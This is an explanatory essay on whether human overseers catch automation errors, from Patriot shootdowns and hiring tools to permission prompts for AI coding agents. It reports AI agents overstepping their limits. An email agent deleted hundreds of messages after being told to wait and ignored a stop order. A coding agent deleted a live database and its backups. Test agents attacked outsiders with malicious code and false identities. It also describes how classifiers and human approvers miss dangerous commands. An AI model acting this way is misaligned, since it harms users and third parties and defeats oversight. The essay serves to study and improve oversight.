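On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery fired in self-defence. In a second incident, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

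According to FlightGlobal, the Tornado's crew thought their identification equipment was working, but it had probably lost power and sent no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. The battery's crew were also operating alone, without their communications suite. They saw what the computer had labelled a missile, apparently heading for them, with no reply to contradict the label and no easy way to ask anyone else.

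According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, more than ten times as long as the Tempe operator would have had from the first radar detection. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But to the crew, waiting for more information was risky, because a real missile could have killed them.

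The Register (2004) relays a CBS report that Patriot computers showed other crews false ballistic missiles. Some corresponded to friendly aircraft and others to nothing, and operators wondered which were real.

The reviews emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the British inquiry agreed the failed equipment had contributed. But the inquiry also found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too loose for the known Iraqi threat and that the rules of engagement did not protect friendly aircraft well enough.

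The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and none caused any damage. But allied aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, the crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. Designers had made the Patriot largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, and the board thought this poorly suited to conditions in which most of the traffic was friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

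*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the most detailed explanation of the crews' behaviour. John Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which investigated the shootdowns at the request of a general troubled by operators' "absolute trust in automation". Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at in the campaign were friendly aircraft.

Hawley traces the trust back over two decades. The army had gradually added automation, which turned operators into supervisors, but it had hardly considered which tasks remained for them or whether they could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the army left this out of training, which consisted largely of routine drills. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much, because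 they did what the army had taught them. The army's own inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

### Attention, information, time and authority

One way to diagnose such accidents is to ask whether an overseer who never lost concentration would have prevented them. Such a person would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but in the Patriot battery they would have seen the same false missile and quite possibly still fired. The Tempe operator had an independent view of the road and did not use it, so the main failure was inattention. The Patriot crew had no independent view of the sky, and the information on their display was wrong. They were also out of the loop, because they had learned to accept the computer's classification instead of judging it, and a camera pointed at their eyes would not have revealed this.

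Time was short in both cases, but for different reasons. A car needs a certain distance to stop, and Uber's software had used up most of the available time before it recognised an emergency. The Patriot crew had time to look again, but they had little information to check, and their training discouraged them from waiting. Giving overseers more time therefore does little unless they can use it to find out whether the machine is wrong.

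Both overseers had formal authority to step in. The Tempe operator could disengage the software at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and the Patriot crew could have held their fire. But authority also depends on what an organisation expects of its people. Uber expected operators to wait until a collision was imminent, and the army emphasised firing early, which left both overseers with less authority in practice. A missile operator who holds fire against the computer's recommendation has to be sure that superiors will accept the decision if the target turns out to be real.

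Most overseers lack more than one of these things. The attendant in the windowless office could not protect anyone from the shuttle even by concentrating harder, and formal authority to overrule the ranking would be of little use to the recruiter with 32 seconds for each CV. Loss of skill is another problem, which appears only when the overseer has noticed the danger and tries to act.

### From roads and radar to AI agents

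Takeover times measured in seconds do not apply to AI agents, which have hardly any equivalent of the two to four seconds in which an alert driver can make the difference. A car at 44 miles an hour cannot pause while its driver thinks, but an agent repairing a payment program can usually wait an hour before it deletes a folder. If nobody has told it to wait, it may delete the folder in a fraction of a second, before anyone could intervene. The overseer therefore tends to have either plenty of time or none, depending on where the agent's designers or users have put pauses.

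The findings about choosing actions are more likely to apply to agents. An agent gathers information, analyses it, selects an action and carries it out, which puts it well past the boundary where the experiments found the largest losses. A programmer who lets it work for two hours has made none of the decisions and may not remember the alternatives, even after watching every command. However, this is an inference from experiments on simulated control tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning's objection applies even more strongly to agents because their work is so varied.

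The agent's overseer is more like the Patriot crew than the Tempe operator, because much of what the overseer knows about the work comes from the agent itself. Unlike the crew, a programmer can check the agent's account against the files and test results, but only if they have the time and skill and suspect they need to.

The Patriot's problem with rare errors also applies to agents. If an agent takes 1,000 steps in a day and two are harmful, someone who reads every step will find that 998 are fine, and that experience teaches people to stop checking. Harmful steps may also be harder to recognise than a pedestrian in the road. For example, a code edit that passes every test can still cause the software to charge some customers twice.

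Expectations differ too. Uber instructed its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and watch the road, whereas people often use an agent so that they can do something else. These users are closer to drivers whose cars allow them to read until a warning sounds. When an alert comes, they first have to work out what the agent has been doing and why. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves a quarter of an hour or more for this before they touched the controls.

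## Whether human approval stops wrong decisions and harmful agent actions

An approval rule makes the system wait until a person agrees, a pause the Tempe operator never had. That person must still recognize a bad proposal and be willing to refuse it, usually after a long series of good ones.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested human approval with people who hire or lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained programs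 to predict from personal details who would do well. A "fair" program used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair program's grades and 477 saw the generic program's grades. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned the group with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

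Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair program, and with the generic program the professionals discriminated against women instead. The generic program also swayed their choices against Italians. Yet the professionals followed neither program closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

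Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. But even weak influence changed which sex was disadvantaged, because the generic program consistently favoured men. The professionals' distrust did not protect women, because they distrusted both programs equally. To prevent the discrimination, they would have had to reject the generic program's advice more often than the fair program's.

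The result casts doubt on Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. These overseers had a specific warning about a specific program, and it did not prevent the discrimination. The warning may have reduced the discrimination, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because no group used the generic program without a warning.

The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic program. Its hiring version was right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair version, and most participants would have earned more by following either program completely. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A recruiter at the supermarket chain would probably be inclined to follow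 the program for similar reasons. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### When people accept wrong advice

A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove automation bias. To isolate the bias, researchers can record a person's judgment before and after the advice and count how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, calls this the more controlled way to measure the bias. It also reports conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, so giving the recruiter more than 32 seconds for each CV might not be enough by itself.

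The effort needed to correct a wrong suggestion seems to affect whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An employer similarly makes overriding a ranking more work than agreeing with it if recruiters must give a written reason only when they override it.

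Researchers at the University of Washington found a stronger influence of AI advice on hiring choices than Gaudeul and colleagues did. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and memberships signalled their race. Participants chose first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices mirrored the bias. With four equally good candidates, they had little reason to disagree with the program, which may explain why they followed it more readily than the European professionals did.

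Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

However, much of this evidence comes from people with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn more by finishing small jobs quickly. In the four that found no bias, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Three other experiments with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who often resisted wrong scores, fit this pattern. Gaudeul and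 colleagues' participants were also professionals, but they were tested on fast addition, a skill people are not normally hired for.

The shortest reported review times come from war. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither account shows how often reviewers rejected wrong targets. To measure this, an army would have to record reviewers' judgments before and after they saw each recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design, but only in a survey, in which people from the US Military Academy and members of the public classified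 aircraft as friendly or hostile.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

A recruiter may approve dozens of recommendations a day, but someone using a coding agent may face hundreds of requests in one session. The best figures come from the AI company Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

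Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone cannot show that, because a recruiter who nearly always agrees with a good program may still read every CV. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command.

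Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed certain commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. A user who works this way is no longer in the loop, regardless of the product's default.

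People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

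That is partly convincing, but most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. About 65 per cent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rise in interruptions therefore shows that users are following the work at least some of the time, but not that they would catch a harmful command.

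Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to see. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

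### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people let through. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

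Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent.

A programmer working on a real project would probably do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. But low stakes do not explain the decline during the session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published when announcing that the classifier would replace prompts by default on most of its plans.

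It found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

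The classifier's 89 per cent catch rate does not hold for every kind of danger. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

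*Shall We Approve?* (2026) reported much worse results. On one set of dangerous tasks, Claude Code with its classifier still carried out the harmful action in 62.7 per cent of cases. Each task had a safe twin in which the corresponding command was harmless, so an approver who saw only text had little basis for telling them apart. The paper's own system gave an AI approver a report of what each command would do. With the report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks and stopped only 1 per cent of the safe twins. Without it, the same approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins because it could not tell which commands were harmful.

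### What a permission prompt shows

Human approvers have the same difficulty as the AI approver. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Some products are more informative when an agent edits a file, because they show the old and new versions side by side.

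Users can approve a command without seeing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they leave out those in which a user read the prompt and refused.

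Even people who check an agent's code carefully may not check its commands. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, changing a live system or running destructive commands, and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that the agent sent a password to another computer while writing it.

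Developers who knew of the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more. The survey figures are self-reported and could be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit to careless approval.

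### Whether people notice a finished mistake

Some approvals come after the agent has finished, when a person decides whether to accept its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check that pointed out the fault. In the other two the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

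Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39 per cent. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. After 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so it apparently does not make up for a lack of programming skill.

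A visible failure made participants more alert, but the effect may have faded after a single correct task. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes similar lapses with an agent that browses the web. Twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, approve its important actions and take over the browser. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed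 it, although the browser, which the participant could also see, showed two.

Unlike the Patriot crew, these participants had information that contradicted the agent, but they did not use it. When people in the later studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's method was reasonable. A reasonable method is weak evidence that a total is correct, because a single wrong ticket price can make the total wrong.

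Supervision did help in an experiment on "dark patterns", web designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as accepting hidden terms. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for such a design when they were supervising an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read the full terms. This caution works when stopping has few consequences. But participants also followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, often missing actions as they did so.

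### A thousand actions, five of them harmful

Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions in a day, and five of them are harmful. The reviewer spends the same time on each action and has the same chance of catching each harmful one, called the catch rate. On average, 5 × (1 − catch rate) harmful actions get through. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance of catching all five is the catch rate to the fifth power. The catch rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to rise with the time spent on each action.

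| Seconds per action | Time to review all 1,000 | Assumed catch rate | Harmful actions let through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 minutes | 10% | 4.5 | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 30 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 60 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

At 30 seconds per action, the review takes more than a full working day, and something harmful still gets through on two days out of three. At a minute per action, one reviewer can't finish in a day. The reviewer would need to catch about 99 per cent of harmful actions to have a 95 per cent chance of a day without harm. In the company's statistics, a reviewer who approved everything would look almost the same as a perfect one, because the first would have an approval rate of 100 per cent and the second 99.5.

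A person who caught harmful actions at the 13.6 per cent rate that Anthropic measured among its testers would let through about 4.3 of the five. This estimate is optimistic for such a long day, because 950 of the 1,000 requests come after the fiftieth, and by then the testers were catching only about 5 per cent of harmful actions. The classifier, which catches 89 per cent, would let through about half an action on average, and there would be a 56 per cent chance that none would get through. It would also block about four harmless actions at the 0.4 per cent false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work.

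Reviewing fewer actions gives the person more time for each, but the selection then matters as much as the review. If a filter picks out 20 actions, including four of the five harmful ones, a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions they see will stop 3.8 on average. At a minute per action, the review takes 20 minutes instead of most of 24 hours. But even an attentive reviewer can't stop the fifth harmful action, because the filter never shows it to them.

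### An agent in an inbox

Approval can also fail because the agent does not wait for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using the AI agent OpenClaw to sort email. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a test inbox with little at stake. When Yue connected it to the main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages.

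Yue had approved none of the deletions but could see them happening. In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, the agent posted its commands in a chat, including one to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked it what it was doing and told it to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A message in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows that the deletions ended only when Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

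Unlike the shuttle attendant, who had a working button but no view of the road, Yue saw the danger but had no working stop within reach. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives Yue's explanation that the larger inbox may have triggered compaction and the instruction to wait may have been lost. In compaction, an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Whatever the cause, the approval rule was only a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the email account enforced it. If the account had required a separate confirmation from Yue before deleting anything, the agent could have lost the instruction without causing harm.

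### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Nobody watching could have stopped the next deletion, because the whole sequence took nine seconds. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Notebookcheck, it ran into a problem with its login credentials and, instead of stopping to ask, deleted the company's live database and all the backups.

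Crane had approved work on the test copy but not the deletion of live data. The agent later acknowledged breaking its safety rules, but Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single request erase a storage volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Its access tokens, which work like passwords for software, had such broad permissions that the agent could reach the live system from the test copy.

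Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the company eventually recovered its data. A prompt from Railway that named the live database and warned that the backups would also be deleted might well have stopped the deletion. Such a request would have been rare and its consequence obvious, unlike the one-line commands a person might approve dozens of times in an afternoon. Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from Crane, who had reasons to share the blame with suppliers, though the missing confirmation step was part of how Railway's service worked.

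### Three days before an alert

In July 2026 staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, took longer to notice what their agents were doing. They had given agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it.

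The staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. They had not approved attacks on outsiders, but they hadn't told the agents to avoid them, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for such behaviour. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's records within minutes and had shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

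They could stop the agents quickly once they knew, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that relying on detection after the fact will not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

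Meanwhile, the project's maintainer had rejected the malicious code at an ordinary approval step, despite pressure from the false identities. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance because there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

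The maintainer had advantages that a programmer approving an agent's commands usually lacks. The proposal came from a stranger with no record of good work to inspire trust. The maintainer could read the whole change before deciding, and none of their own work was held up by the decision. Turning down contributions is also normal in open-source projects. If the same contributor had sent fifty useful changes that week, the maintainer would have been in much the same position as Anthropic's testers late in a session.

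## What helps overseers keep their understanding

Few overseers have the advantages that helped the maintainer turn down the agent's malicious code, so most organisations would have to create them deliberately. Engineers and psychologists have proposed many ways to do so but have tried few of them on people doing real work, and much of the field evidence comes from cars. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

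### Keeping people in the task

One remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem is to leave overseers part of the work. In adaptive automation, the machine does more or less of the task depending on the person's state and the surroundings. A car might steer in heavy traffic, then return the steering to the driver on an empty road when their attention drifts. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) suggests this could prevent both overreliance and underuse, but gives no results for it. The paper also says that drivers must know exactly what they are responsible for at each moment, which becomes harder if the car keeps changing those responsibilities.

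*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) reports what pilots thought of a cockpit assistant that adapts its guidance to them. One feared that pilots would get used to the system deciding for them and react more slowly. Participants and outside experts wanted to keep paper checklists as well.

A simpler approach is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, describes a survey of people whose cars have partial automation. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Drivers may behave differently on the road from how they say they would.

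Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skills. Half a day a week would take up a tenth of their working time. Evidence that skills fade supports this practice but does not show that half a day is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, cites research on doctors who perform colonoscopies as part of its evidence that expertise erodes even in safety-critical work. Neither adaptive automation nor regular manual practice is backed by a published trial involving AI agents.

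### What drivers learn from staged alerts

Many cars are designed to detect inattention and respond with increasingly forceful alerts. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car used the force of the driver's hands on the wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light, then a red icon with one tone, then two tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone while slowing down and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

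The drivers received 3,858 alerts in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 alerts escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of escalation fell by 64 per cent.

Over the same period, however, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent. Around the alerts, drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. The sensor was also poor at detecting when drivers were paying attention, since about half the alerts went to drivers with at least one hand on the wheel.

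The alerts therefore changed behaviour in real traffic, but drivers learned to satisfy a sensor. With only 14 drivers, one person can also strongly affect the results, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The same IIHS article also describes a month-long study of 29 Volvo drivers. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than without it. The group with the latest attention reminders was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system, though the researchers could not tell whether differences between groups came from the software.

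Cameras that track the driver's eyes come closer to measuring attention, and drivers seem to tolerate them. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 Subaru owners in which 87 per cent said they had the camera system on for most or all of their trips. This is evidence that drivers accept the system, but not that it reduces crashes.

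Eye tracking may be less useful for people who supervise AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the gaze and heart activity of their 36 participants, and neither reliably predicted who would find a silent fault in the agent's code. Participants who found the fault spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. The participants who found it may have been reading or thinking during that time. A monitoring system that treated inactivity as inattention would have interrupted them more than those who missed the fault.

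### Practising on failures

The Patriot crews trained largely on routine drills. Sterz and colleagues recommend exposing overseers to system errors during training, and cite research suggesting that this helps people recognise the same errors when they later occur in the real system.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this with a coding agent. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. Seeing their failures may have taught them that code can pass its checks and still be wrong. But they had also had more practice by then, and the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Nearly half the faults still went unfixed in the second round, and participants' average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09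 out of five.

The evidence for failure training with agents is promising but comes only from the laboratory. Trainers also need realistic faults, and have to replace them when a new model makes different mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the output

A recruiter who sees a high score before reading a CV tends to notice whatever supports it, which psychologists call anchoring. The software can reduce anchoring by withholding the score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion, or by making the recruiter think for a while before deciding. Sterz and colleagues report that enforced thinking seems to partly counter anchoring, but that people are less willing to accept a system that demands it. Recording the first opinion also lets an employer measure automation bias.

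The main drawback of forming an independent opinion is the time it takes. If each opinion takes four minutes, the recruiter with 900 CVs would need 60 hours, so the method is better suited to a small number of important decisions.

Having overseers form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is hard to apply to AI agents, because a programmer who worked out every repair first would be doing the agent's job. In a lighter version, the programmer might write down, before opening the agent's work, which files should have changed and what test would expose a mistake. This version is untested, and the existing evidence for judging first comes from experiments on advice about single decisions.

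### Showing assumptions and uncertainty

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make an agent's work easier to check. Twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, which presented the process as a flowchart, focused on citations or set out the task's specification. Participants found the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the family's aquarium passes, it might list the assumption that a two-year-old enters free, which a parent can look up. Another 12 people tried it. The time they took to find errors fell by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 higher than with the old display.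 The laboratory samples were small, but the results suggest that people's speed and confidence are not reliable measures of how well an interface works.

An interface can also show uncertainty by offering several answers. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the program goes ahead with it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. But the person cannot choose the right answer if the set omits it, and it is hard to see how a program would list every acceptable way for an agent to repair a payment system.

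### Why explanations can increase misplaced trust

An explanation gives the overseer a reason to accept an output, even if the output is wrong. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a folder and explains that nobody has opened it for 11 months. The explanation is clear and true, so the overseer might approve the deletion without looking inside the folder, which contains records that the accountant needs once a year.

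Mitchell and colleagues point out that people rarely examine every detail of an explanation, so it can anchor their judgement. People also tend to treat fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and the explanation may be false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that summaries emphasising the overall process worsened overreliance, apparently because a sensible plan can hide a badly executed step.

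Explanations are more useful if they give overseers something to check independently. For the folder, a list of its contents and its owner's name would be better than another paragraph of reasoning. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

### Fewer approvals and second opinions

An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible or high-stakes actions can keep its requests few enough for someone to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent could also offer alternatives instead of a single proposal. For routine work, it could finish a batch and show all the changes together. Batch review comes too late for an irreversible action, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions need approval first, as Baum and colleagues' agenda requires.

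Many companies already pause agents often so that a person can intervene. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This is evidence that companies use such pauses, but not that the pauses prevent harm.

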